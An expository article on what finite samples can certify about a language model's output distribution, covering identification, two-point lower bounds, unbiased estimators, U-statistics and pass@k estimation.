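# What finite samples can certify about a model's output distribution

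## What an evaluation samples and what it means to certify a property

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. The software that runs it picks each successive token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to those probabilities, so entering the same prompt twice usually yields two different responses. The probabilities of all possible responses form the model's output distribution. Developers, auditors and regulators want to know facts about that distribution, such as how often the model solves a problem and how often, if ever, it helps someone commit a crime. Their evidence comes from an evaluation, which is a finite sample of responses with a score for each.

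Even with full access to the model, evaluators would still need to sample. Many of the properties they want to measure are averages over every possible response, with each response's score weighted by its probability. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) states that there are infinitely many possible strings and that exact summation over them is generally infeasible. Evaluators therefore rely on samples, and the question is how much a sample of a given size can establish about the whole distribution.

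### From prompt to score

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) describe an evaluation as a chain in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. A prompt comes from a distribution over prompts, and the model samples a response to it. A grader (a person, an answer key or another model) then uses the prompt and the response to assign a score, which may be pass or fail, a number or a category. In their set-up, the evaluator sees only the score, and so learns about the model only through the distribution of scores that the whole chain produces.

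An evaluation draws a prompt at random and then draws a response from the model, and the evaluator can repeat either step. An evaluator who draws a thousand responses to one fixed prompt can estimate the output distribution for that prompt but learns nothing about any other. With one response to each of a thousand freshly drawn prompts, the evaluator can estimate the output distribution averaged over prompts, but learns very little about any single prompt.

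Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models that had been trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always choosing the most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random responses per request, 74% of the requests yielded at least one harmful response. Most of those requests may produce harm only once in thousands of tries, so the 74% is not the share of responses that are harmful, but a single response per request could not have revealed it.

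Repeating old prompts has the opposite limitation, because it can't show how much a score depends on which questions were chosen. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that always give the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. Asking the same questions again would give the same scores. But another 100 questions of the same kind would move either score by about 5 points by chance, so the gap of 2 is no evidence that the second model is better in general. Wang notes that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions, such as a published driving test or a list of open problems, can ignore this variation.

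NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) supposes that the benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. This is an assumption about how the benchmark was created, and the scores alone cannot confirm it.

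### Properties, estimators and bounds

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the prompts in some stated distribution, and that it either always fails or never fails on a given prompt. (If its responses vary, p is the chance of failure averaged over prompts, and nothing below changes.) An evaluator draws n prompts, runs the model once on each, and counts K failures.

A property, or functional, of a distribution is any number one can compute from it, such as its mean, variance or entropy. The failure rate p is a property of the score distribution. So is the answer to "does this model ever fail?", written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two properties of the same distribution can differ greatly in how hard they are to certify.

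An estimator is a rule that turns the sample into a guess at the property. It is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the property for every distribution the evaluator allows for. The observed rate K/n is unbiased for p because each draw adds 1 to the count with probability p, so K averages np. Unbiasedness concerns only the average over many evaluations and does not guarantee that any single estimate is accurate. If p = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the observed rate is 0 in about 90% of samples, 0.001 in about 9%, and higher in the rest. Its average is exactly 0.0001, although no single sample can produce that rate.

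An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as n increases. K/n is both unbiased and consistent, but an estimator can have either property without the other. Using only the first score gives an unbiased estimator of p that never improves as n grows. The estimator (K+1)/(n+2) is slightly biased but still converges to p. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy at any particular n.

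Identification comes before either question. A property is identified if the law of the observed data fixes its value, so that two models with different values of the property cannot produce the same data law. *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) starts from this definition, which is standard in causal inference. In the running example, p is identified as long as the grader is right. Suppose instead that the grader misses an unknown fraction of failures. A model that fails on 2% of prompts, with a grader who misses half of the failures, then produces the same distribution of scores as a model that fails on 1% with a grader who misses none, so no number of draws could distinguish them.

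Identification is necessary but far from sufficient for certifying a property from finite samples. Maclaren and Nicholson show that it guarantees a rule that returns the right value when given the exact distribution of the data. Finite samples only approximate that distribution, and the rule may be discontinuous, in which case even a very close approximation can produce an answer far from the right one.

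A confidence bound is a limit computed from the sample that is correct with at least a stated probability, whichever distribution in the allowed class is the true one. A 95% upper confidence bound U on the failure rate p satisfies U ≥ p in at least 95% of samples, whatever the value of p. The probability comes from the random sampling, since p is a fixed number that the evaluator doesn't know. Statisticians call a bound distribution-free if the allowed class is broad and the bound assumes no formula for the distribution's shape.

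Popular methods fail the requirement that coverage hold for every p. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, so after 1,000 draws with no failure it is 0 plus or minus 0. *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for testing control policies as black boxes, rejects this interval for safety work because its actual coverage falls far below the stated level when p is near 0 or 1. It instead uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which inverts the exact binomial probabilities and has at least the stated coverage for every sample size and every p.

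The rule "report U = 1, whatever the data" always gives a valid bound, but a useless one. To certify a property, an evaluator must give a valid confidence bound that is tight enough to establish the claim under stated assumptions. Wu and colleagues require both validity and tightness in their definition of a successful evaluation. Its estimate must fall within a chosen distance of the true value with at least a chosen probability, for every model in the class under consideration and not just the models the evaluator expects.

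### What the evaluator usually assumes

Nearly all such guarantees depend on the same assumptions: the draws are independent and come from the distribution the claim is about, the model stays the same throughout, and the grader is right.

Benchmark questions are often not independent draws, so the number of questions can overstate the precision of a score. Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to get several of them wrong. For Anthropic models on DROP, a benchmark of this kind, Miller computed a standard error of 1.34 points when he accounted for the grouping and 0.44 points, about a third as large, when he treated every question as a separate draw. Pooling repeated answers to the same prompts causes a similar problem. A hundred responses to each of ten prompts are not a thousand independent draws from the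 distribution averaged over prompts, because the evaluator has sampled only ten prompts.

The assumption that the model stays unchanged is easier to defend, at least for someone who controls the model. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) compared per-problem success rates across five independent sessions with a fixed model at fixed settings. After subtracting the noise expected from finite sessions, the remaining variation between sessions was only about 0.0007 on a correlation scale where 0 means none. This result doesn't cover a hosted model that its provider updates in the middle of a test. The sampling settings must also stay the same, because changing them can change the output distribution being sampled. Temperature, for example, controls how random the choice of tokens is, and Miller gives a simple true-or-false case in which lowering it from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 2/3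 to 3/4.

Angell and colleagues count a response as harmful when a judge model scores it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their samples directly estimate how often the judge gives such scores. Estimating how often responses are actually harmful also requires some knowledge of the judge's errors.

### The two-point argument

Even if all of these assumptions hold, there are things that no sample of a given size can show. Most proofs of this rest on one argument, named after Lucien Le Cam, which depends on whether two models could differ in the property and yet produce almost the same data.

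The total variation (TV) distance makes "almost the same" precise. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two probability laws assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0, when the laws coincide, to 1, when some event is certain under one law and impossible under the other.

Suppose the property's value is higher for model B than for model A by D. The evaluator's record consists of n scores, and TV is the total variation distance between the record's joint distribution under A and under B. A fair coin flip selects one of the models. The evaluator sees the record from that model, but not the result of the flip, and returns an estimate of the property.

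Any estimator can be used to guess which model produced the data, by guessing B if the estimate is above the midpoint between the two true values and A if it is below. When the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least D/2.

How often must such a guess be wrong? Let S be the set of records that lead to the guess "B". The guess is wrong if the coin chose A and the record falls in S, or if the coin chose B and the record falls outside S. The chance of an error is therefore

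½·P_A(S) + ½·(1 − P_B(S)) = ½ − ½·(P_B(S) − P_A(S)).

The last bracket is a difference between the probabilities that two laws give to the same event, so it cannot exceed TV. Whatever the rule, the chance of a wrong guess is at least (1 − TV)/2. Each wrong guess costs at least D/2, so the average error is at least

(D/2) × (1 − TV)/2 = (D/4)(1 − TV).

This is an average over the coin toss, so the expected error is at least that large for at least one of the two models. The derivation doesn't depend on how the estimator works, so the result holds for any estimator.

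*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves the inequality in this form, and the same reduction from estimating to guessing appears in standard lecture notes such as *Advanced Statistical Theory I* (Balakrishnan and Tong, 2020). The general statement in *Le Cam's two-point method* (Han, 2021) gives a bound twice as large for absolute error, (D/2)(1 − TV). The derivation above gives a smaller bound because it leaves out the error of estimates that fall on the correct side of the midpoint but still miss the true value. The method is still in use, and *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) applies a version that compares two groups of distributions instead of two single distributions.

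Evaluations can easily miss rare differences. Suppose A and B behave identically except on outputs that have total probability e. One draw misses those outputs with probability 1 − e, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − e)^n. For e = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, that is 0.9999^1,000, so about 90% of such evaluations would not show the difference.

If both models run on the same prompts with the same random numbers, their records can differ only if some draw hits the rare outputs, which has probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. The probability of any event differs between the two laws by at most the chance that the records differ. The total variation distance is therefore at most 1 − (1 − e)^n, and the unavoidable average error is at least (D/4)(1 − e)^n.

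In the running example, suppose model A never fails and model B fails on one prompt in 10,000. If the property is the failure rate, then D is 0.0001 and the bound after 1,000 draws is about 0.00002, which is too small to worry most people. If the property is whether the model ever fails, then D is 1 and the bound is about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 0.45 with Han's constant). The bounds differ only because the property does, since the models, the data and the distance between the laws are the same in both cases.

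Confidence bounds have the same limitation. A 95% upper bound on the failure rate, computed from a thousand draws, usually cannot rule out a rate of one in 10,000, even when the true rate is zero. To be valid, the bound must be 0.0001 or higher in at least 95% of samples from B. The probability of any event differs by at most about 0.095 between A's and B's records, so the bound must also be 0.0001 or higher in at least roughly 85% of samples from A, which never fails.

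More draws make a rare output more likely to appear, but the number needed grows as 1/e, where e is the output's probability. Srivastava calculates that 2,996 draws suffice for a 95% chance of seeing an output of probability 0.001 at least once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which concerns models that reproduce their training text, also gives a figure of about 3,000. For the one-in-10,000 failure, the same formula gives about 30,000 draws, and even then the chance of seeing it at least once is only 95%.

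Knowing whether a property has an unbiased estimator does not settle whether a sample can certify it, or vice versa. Whether an unbiased estimator exists depends on the property's algebraic form as a function of the output probabilities, while certification depends on how much the property can differ between models whose data look nearly alike.

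## Which properties have an unbiased estimator

Suppose that each of n attempts at a task fails independently with probability p. The evaluator picks a rule T that turns the record of successes and failures into a number. Which functions of p can be the average value of such a rule?

The order of the tosses carries no information about p. The evaluator can therefore replace T by its average over all records with the same number of failures, and this leaves its overall average unchanged. Write t_j for the value when there are j failures, and C(n,j) for the number of ways to choose j tosses out of n. Then

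E[T] = Σ t_j · C(n,j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to n.

Multiplied out, this is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, meaning that no power of p higher than n appears. Conversely, every polynomial in p of degree at most n can be written this way with a suitable choice of the t_j, because the n + 1 expressions C(n,j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j) are linearly independent and the polynomials of degree at most n form a space of dimension n + 1. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives this short proof and credits the result to *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (Halmos, 1946).

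A property of the coin therefore has an unbiased estimator from n tosses exactly when it is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The failure rate p requires one toss. p³, the chance that three attempts in a row all fail, requires three, and pass@k, which is 1 − p^k here, requires k.

Many familiar quantities are not polynomials, and no fixed number of tosses gives an unbiased estimate of them. One is 1/p, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, but the average of T cannot exceed the largest of T's finitely many possible values. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are also unbounded, so the same argument applies. The standard deviation of a single toss, √(p(1 − p)), never exceeds ½, so it needs a different argument. If it were a polynomial, it would have degree 1, because its square p(1 − p) has degree 2. But the square of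 a degree-1 polynomial is zero at only one point, and p(1 − p) is zero at both 0 and 1.

There is no unbiased estimator of 1/p even if the evaluator knows that p lies between, say, 0.1 and 0.2. If a polynomial g equalled 1/p on that interval, then p·g(p) − 1 would be zero at infinitely many points. Only a polynomial that is zero everywhere has infinitely many zeros, but this one equals −1 at p = 0. Similarly, *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) proves that if an estimator of an exponential family's parameter is unbiased on an interval of values, it is unbiased on the whole range. Exponential families are a class of models that includes the coin and the normal distribution.

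Prior knowledge does help when a single point keeps the property from being a polynomial. The distance between p and ½ has a corner at ½, so it is not a polynomial on the full range. If an evaluator already knows that p is above ½, the distance is p − ½, and one toss is enough for an unbiased estimate.

### Mixtures and degree

Most scores take more than two values, and a language model has an enormous number of possible responses. The statisticians Peter Bickel and Erich Lehmann extended the polynomial test to such cases in 1969 by using mixtures of distributions. A draw from the mixture aF + (1 − a)G comes from F with probability a and from G otherwise. Distribution-free claims usually cover so many distributions that they also cover any mixture of two of them.

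Suppose T is an unbiased estimator of a property q and uses n draws. Each draw from the mixture comes from F with probability a, so

q(aF + (1 − a)G) = Σ C(n,j) · a^j · (1 − a)^(n − j) · E[T given that j of the draws came from F].

The last factor doesn't depend on a, so an estimable property is a polynomial in a of degree at most n along every mixture. The degree of a property is the smallest number of draws from which it has an unbiased estimator.

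Bickel and Lehmann's theorem also has a converse, which requires that the class of distributions be closed under mixing and that the property have an unbiased estimator for some finite number of draws. If the property is then a polynomial of degree at most m along every mixture, m draws are enough for an unbiased estimator. This follows from expanding q(F) in powers of F − G, where G is a distribution that the evaluator knows completely. All terms beyond the m-th power vanish. Each remaining term involves at most m draws from F, and the evaluator can calculate the averages over G without sampling.

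The second condition rules out some properties, such as the height of a probability density at a fixed point x, over all distributions with continuous densities. For a mixture of densities f and g with weights a and 1 − a, this height is a·f(x) + (1 − a)·g(x), which has degree 1. By the theorem, if any unbiased estimator existed, there would be one that used a single draw. Its average would have to be 0 for every density that is 0 at x. That forces the estimator to be 0 almost everywhere, so its average would be wrong for every density that is positive at x. Liu and Brown also use density estimation as an example in *Nonexistence of Informative Unbiased Estimators in Singular Problems*, and note that all existing informative estimators in such problems are biased.

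This difficulty disappears when there are finitely many possible outputs. A property that passes the mixture test is then a polynomial in the output probabilities, and every such polynomial has an unbiased estimator. According to *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017), a polynomial of degree d has exactly one symmetric unbiased estimator (one that ignores the order of the draws) for each sample size of at least d, and in general none for smaller samples. A model with a cap on response length has finitely many possible responses, so the mixture test determines which of its properties have an unbiased estimator.

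The theorem does not apply to classes that are not closed under mixing, which include most textbook families with a fixed formula. One example is the Gamma family, a two-parameter model for positive data. *On point estimators for Gamma and Beta distributions* (Papadatos, 2022) shows that the shape parameter has an unbiased estimator if and only if there are at least four draws, and that the best such estimator has finite variance only with at least six. Anyone using this estimator to evaluate a model would first have to argue that the scores follow a Gamma distribution.

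### The test applied to common properties

A single failing mixture rules out a property, and one simple mixture is enough for most of the properties that fail. Let F always give the score 1 and G always give the score 0, so that the mixture gives 1 with probability a. Collision probability in the table is the chance that two independent draws are identical. Entropy is the average of −log(probability) over outputs, and it measures how spread out the output distribution is.

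| Property | Value along the mixture | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | a | 1 |
| Variance | a(1 − a) | 2 |
| Collision probability | a² + (1 − a)² | 2 |
| Standard deviation | √(a(1 − a)) | none |
| Median | 0 if a < ½, 1 if a > ½ | none |
| Entropy | −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) | none |
| Largest output probability | the larger of a and 1 − a | none |
| Total variation distance to a fair coin | distance between a and ½ | none |

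The table shows only that one draw is too few to estimate the variance or the collision probability without bias. The estimators below show that two are enough.

The median and the entropy have no unbiased estimator because neither is a polynomial in the output probabilities. The median can jump when those probabilities change slightly, which a polynomial cannot do, though ranking the scores still gives good confidence intervals for it. The slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a approaches 0, while a polynomial has a finite slope everywhere. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) also concludes that entropy has no unbiased estimator, since every estimator's average is a polynomial in the output probabilities.

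The largest output probability and the total variation distance both have a corner at a = ½. In work by Berta and colleagues, the total variation distance appears as a calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's predicted probabilities and the true ones. If a classifier predicts ½ for every case and the true frequency is θ, its calibration error is |θ − ½|, which has no unbiased estimator at any sample size.

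The argument for ratios uses a different mixture. One example of a ratio is the failure rate on medical questions in a sample of questions of all kinds, which is the probability that a question is medical and the model fails on it, divided by the probability that it is medical. Let F produce only medical questions, all of which the model fails, and let G produce medical questions half the time, none of which the model fails. Under the mixture aF + (1 − a)G, the ratio is a/(a + (1 − a)/2) = 2a/(1 + a). This is not a polynomial in a. If it were a polynomial r(a), then (1 + a)·r(a) would equal 2a for every number a, but at a = −1 the left side is 0 and the right side is −2.

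In practice this matters very little. An evaluator who can sample medical questions directly is estimating a mean, which has degree 1. Even in the mixed sample, the observed failure rate among medical questions is unbiased when the sample contains at least one. If 5% of questions are medical and the evaluator draws 100, about 0.6% of such samples contain no medical questions, and all of the bias comes from what the evaluator reports in those cases.

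### Building the estimator

When a property has finite degree r, some function h of r draws has the right average. Statisticians call h a kernel. With a larger sample of n draws, the evaluator could apply h to the first r and ignore the rest, but it is better to apply it to every set of r draws and average:

U = (1/C(n,r)) · Σ h(x_i1, …, x_ir), summed over all sets of r draws.

This is a U-statistic. The U stands for "unbiased", as *Total variation distance between stochastic polynomials and invariance principles* (2017) explains. Each term has the right expected value, so U does too. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (2023) points out that the kernel h can always be made symmetric by averaging it over the orderings of its arguments.

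For the variance, the kernel is (x₁ − x₂)²/2. With three scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the three pairs give 0.045, 0.245 and 0.08, which average about 0.123. The usual formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by n − 1, gives the same answer. *Higher order influence functions and minimax estimation of nonlinear functionals* (2008) uses this formula as its example of a second-order U-statistic, one whose kernel takes two draws.

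For the collision probability, the kernel is 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise, so U is the share of matching pairs. Suppose ten responses to one prompt consist of one answer five times, another three times and a third twice. There are 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 matching pairs out of 45, so U is about 0.31. Summing the squares of the observed frequencies instead gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This method gives too high an estimate on average because it counts each response as a match for itself.

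Halmos proved that if the class contains all discrete distributions, the average over all the sets is the only symmetric unbiased estimator of an estimable property for a given sample size, and no other unbiased estimator has lower variance. Requiring unbiasedness over a broad class also leaves little choice in linear regression, where Portnoy (2022) found that any estimator that is unbiased for a moderately large family of error distributions must be a linear function of the data.

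The one remaining choice can give impossible estimates. Halmos remarked on "a paradoxical situation" in estimating the square of a mean. The kernel is x₁x₂, so with one score of −1 and one of 1, the estimate is −1, although a square can't be negative. No unbiased estimator of the squared mean avoids negative values. Suppose an unbiased estimator T is never negative, and scores are −1 or 1 with equal probability. The squared mean is 0, so T must average 0, which requires it to equal 0 on every sample of such scores. But then T also averages 0 when 90% of the scores are 1 and the squared mean is 0.64, so it is biased. *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems* (2016) proves general versions of this result for estimators that may only return values the property can take.

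### Letting the number of draws vary

All these impossibility results assume that the evaluator fixes the sample size n in advance. If the evaluator uses the data to decide when to stop sampling, the estimator's expected value can be an infinite series, which need not be a polynomial.

The simplest case is 1/p. If we run the model until it first fails, the number of attempts N equals k with probability p(1 − p)^(k − 1), and its average is exactly 1/p. The procedure never ends if the model never fails. For a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts, the average of N is 10,000, but the middle 95% of its distribution runs from about 250 to about 37,000. An evaluator who sees N = 10,000 gets a 95% confidence interval for 1/p from about 2,700 to about 395,000.

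Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann (2014) apply the same idea to entropy in *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number*. They draw one response, then keep drawing until it appears again, which takes N further draws. The entropy estimate is 1 + ½ + … + 1/(N − 1), or 0 if N = 1. If the first response has probability p_i, this sum has expected value −log p_i, and averaging over the first response gives the entropy. N is also an unbiased estimate of the number of possible outputs M, because its expected value given the first response is 1/p_i, and Σ p_i · (1/p_i) = M.

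Each entropy estimate takes M further draws on average, where M is the number of different responses the model can give, however unequal their probabilities are. If a model can give a million different responses, one estimate takes a million further draws on average, even if ten of those responses have nearly all the probability. Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann warn that a single estimate "will have unusable confidence limits" and that the evaluator cannot know the sample size beforehand.

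A more general method is randomised truncation, which Cesa-Bianchi, Shalev Shwartz and Shamir (2010), in *Online Learning of Noisy Data with Kernels*, took from an obscure paper of the early 1960s. The goal is to estimate f(μ), where μ is the mean of a score and f is a continuous function. Choose polynomials Q₁, Q₂, … of increasing degree that converge to f, and set Q₀ = 0. Pick a random whole number N, which equals n with probability w_n. Draw N scores, use products of different scores to estimate the powers of μ without bias, and report the resulting estimate of

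(Q_N(μ) − Q_(N−1)(μ)) / w_N.

Averaging over N multiplies each difference by w_n, which cancels the division. This leaves the sum (Q₁ − Q₀) + (Q₂ − Q₁) + …, which equals f(μ).

Dividing by w_N produces huge estimates when N takes a rare value. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues report that, when each draw is a coin toss, f must have a continuous derivative if the estimate and the number of draws both have finite variance. This excludes the total variation distance to a fair coin, which has a corner, and the standard deviation and entropy of a coin, whose slopes become infinite as the probability of heads approaches 0 or 1.

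Unbiased estimators of smooth functions can also perform badly. Consider 1/p, where p is the probability that a run fails. An evaluator tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, counts the number of tails N, and runs the model N times. The evaluator reports 2^(N+1) if no run fails, and 0 otherwise. N equals n with probability 1/2^(n+1), so the average report is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which is 1/p. This estimator is unbiased and runs the model once on average. But when p is 0.0001, the true value is 10,000, and only about one evaluation in 8,192 reports more than 8,192. Very rare, very large reports bring the average up to 10,000, and the variance is infinite.

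Biasing the coin towards tails makes N larger and the estimates less extreme. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analyse, N is at least z with probability c^(−z) for a chosen c above 1, and the method uses 1/(c − 1) draws on average. The estimate of 1/p has finite variance only if c·(1 − p) is below 1. When p is 0.0001, this condition requires more than 9,999 draws on average, about as many as waiting for a failure would take.

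### Whether bias matters

One traditional reason to require an unbiased estimator is that "the best estimator" is otherwise meaningless. A rule that ignores the data and always reports 0.3 is unbeatable when the true value is 0.3, so no estimator has the smallest average squared error for every true value (Simon Fraser University, *STAT 801* lectures). Requiring unbiasedness excludes such rules, and Halmos's theorem then identifies the best of the remaining estimators. But which estimator is best depends on how spread is measured. *A Note on the Theory of Unbiassed Estimation* (Basu, 1955) showed that a slight change to the definition of variance leaves no best unbiased estimator, even for the mean of a normal population.

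For a single evaluation, total error matters more than bias. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so a little bias can reduce the total error if it lowers the variance enough. With K failures in ten attempts and p equal to ½, the average squared error of the unbiased estimator K/10 is 0.025, and that of the biased estimator (K + 1)/12 is about 0.017. If p is 0, the unbiased estimator is always right, while the biased one always equals about 0.083.

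A property that has no unbiased estimator can still be estimated accurately. For example, the square root of the sample variance is a biased but consistent estimate of the standard deviation. For smooth properties, Withers and Nadarajah give corrected estimators that reduce the bias to order 1/n², 1/n³ or any higher power of 1/n. These estimators are exactly unbiased when the property is a polynomial of low enough degree.

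Some of the best biased estimators are built from unbiased ones. Hao and Orlitsky (2019), in *Unified Sample-Optimal Property Estimation in Near-Linear Time*, use an output's observed frequency to find a small interval that probably contains its true probability. On that interval they replace the property's formula with a low-degree polynomial and estimate the polynomial without bias. A higher degree would fit the formula better but would usually increase the variance. When the draws far outnumber the possible outputs, plugging the observed frequencies into the original formula already uses close to the fewest samples possible for most of the properties they consider, so the polynomial is unnecessary.

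Sometimes it is enough to know the direction of the bias. Berta and colleagues accept an estimate of calibration error whose average is never above the true value. In the coin example, their approach amounts to using some of the tosses to guess whether θ is above or below ½, then measuring the average distance from ½ in that direction on the other tosses. If θ is 0.6 and the guess comes from the majority of 101 tosses, the guess is wrong about 2% of the time, and the estimate averages about 0.096 instead of the true 0.1. A single estimate can still be too high, so it is not a confidence bound.

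Confidence bounds don't need an unbiased estimator. After 1,000 attempts with no failures, the exact 95% upper bound on p is about 0.003. Equivalently, 1/p is at least 334, with the same 95% guarantee. Bounds carry over in this way through any increasing or decreasing function, so a bound on the variance gives a bound on the standard deviation. Applying such a function to an unbiased estimator generally makes it biased, since, for example, the average of 1/X is generally not 1 over the average of X.

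Unbiasedness matters most when an evaluation averages over many prompts with only a few responses to each. Suppose the true collision probability is 0.3 on every prompt and the evaluator draws ten responses per prompt. Summing the squares of the observed frequencies gives 0.37 on average. Averaging over 1,000 prompts cancels most of the random error but none of the bias, so the result stays close to 0.37. The share of response pairs that match is just as noisy on any one prompt, but its average over the prompts is close to 0.3.

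## Success within k attempts

Repeated attempts help anyone who can recognise a success. A programmer can test each answer until one passes, and an attacker can repeat a harmful request until the model complies. Their chance of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

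An airline that lets a model change bookings needs the model to succeed every time, so the relevant property is the probability that all k attempts succeed. This probability is p^k, and researchers write it as pass^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its tasks, and it can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. If a model succeeds half the time on every task, its pass@10 is 0.999 and its pass^10 is 0.001. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has the same average success rate, but its pass@10 and pass^10 are both 0.5. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that putting the average rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k can overstate pass@k when tasks differ in difficulty.

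The choice of k can change the result of a comparison. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared a model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks of five kinds. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the kind of task, but the confidence intervals for the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 included zero. This is probably because training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

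### The unbiased estimator

The standard estimator of pass@k comes from a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen and colleagues. Suppose that c of n independent attempts at a task succeed. Any k of those attempts, chosen without looking at the results, all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of all such sets that contain only failures is therefore an unbiased estimate of (1 − p)^k. There are C(n,k) sets of k attempts, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@k is

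1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

This is a U-statistic whose kernel takes k draws. The same count for successes gives C(c,k)/C(n,k) as the unbiased estimate of pass^k.

If two of ten attempts succeed, for example, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Substituting the observed success rate c/n into the formula instead gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which is about 0.67 here.

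The plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low on average. It equals the chance of finding a success when drawing k attempts from the record with replacement, so the same failed attempt can be drawn several times. Milletarì and Kundu describe the plug-in estimate of pass^k the same way, and note that it is too high on average. Both biases follow from Jensen's inequality, because x^k is convex and so its average over a fluctuating x is at least its value at the average x. With two attempts and p = ½, the plug-in estimate of pass@2 is 0, 0.75 or 1, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Its average is 0.625, while the true value is 0.75.

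The bias can be very large when successes are rare. If p is 0.001, pass@1000 is 0.63, but the plug-in estimate from 100 attempts averages about 0.095. About 90% of records with 100 attempts contain no success, which makes the estimate 0. In the other records it is almost exactly 1.

The unbiased formula requires k to be at most n, since a record of n attempts contains no set of more than n. Every unbiased formula has this restriction, because pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in the success probability. When k equals n, the estimate for one task is still crude, since it is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often ranks models unstably when trials are few. They propose Bayesian estimates of the success probability instead, which changes the property being measured.

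### More tasks do not replace more attempts

Evaluators often have many tasks but few attempts at each. Enough tasks could plausibly make up for the missing attempts, since the pooled results show a good deal about how success rates vary.

An evaluator draws tasks at random from one of two populations and makes three attempts at each. In population A, half of the tasks have a success rate of 1/4 and half have 3/4. In population B, the success rate is 0 for 1/8 of the tasks, 1/2 for 3/4 of them, and 1 for the remaining 1/8. In both populations, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are 7/32, 9/32, 9/32 and 7/32, so even a million tasks with three attempts each would give no evidence about which population they came from. Yet pass@4 is 0.840 in A and 0.828 in B. As k grows, pass@k tends to 1 in A but to 0.875 in B, because one in eight of B's tasks is impossible.

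The number of successes in three attempts has the same distribution in both populations because their first three moments are equal. The j-th moment is the average of p^j over tasks, which is also the probability that j attempts at a random task all succeed. The first three moments are 1/2, 5/16 and 7/32 in both populations, but the fourth is 0.160 in A and 0.172 in B. With four attempts per task, exactly two succeed on 21% of tasks in A and 28% in B, so a few hundred tasks would usually be enough to tell the populations apart.

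Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that this happens for every number of attempts. In their set-up, each task's success rate p follows an unknown distribution F, and the evaluator sees how many of n independent attempts succeed on each randomly drawn task. The distribution of those counts fixes the first n moments of F. It therefore identifies the average of any polynomial in p of degree at most n, including pass@k for every k up to n. For every k above n, there are two distributions F that produce the same distribution of counts but different values of pass@k.

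The positive half of the proof uses the n + 1 polynomials from the coin-toss argument for unbiased estimators, which span all polynomials of degree at most n. The probability of each count is the average over tasks of one of these polynomials, so the count probabilities and the first n moments determine each other.

For the negative half, Singh and Singh start with success rates spread uniformly between 0 and 1. They add a small multiple of the Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1, shifted to that interval. Its product with any polynomial of degree at most n integrates to zero, so adding it changes none of the count probabilities. It does change pass@k when k is above n, because its product with (1 − p)^k then has a nonzero integral. With 64 attempts per task, this method can produce a population that has the same count distribution as the uniform one, but in which the share of tasks still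 unsolved after very many attempts is a fifth as large.

The shape of the curve can differ too. In the uniform population, the share unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), a power law. Singh and Singh construct another population with finitely many different success rates. It gives the same counts for 64 attempts, but its unsolved share eventually falls exponentially. Counts from 64 attempts per task therefore cannot establish a power law without further assumptions.

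For a single task, pass@1000 has no unbiased estimator from three attempts, but it is identified, because the distribution of the results determines p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. For a population of tasks, pass@1000 is generally not identified from three attempts per task, which is a more serious problem than having no unbiased estimator.

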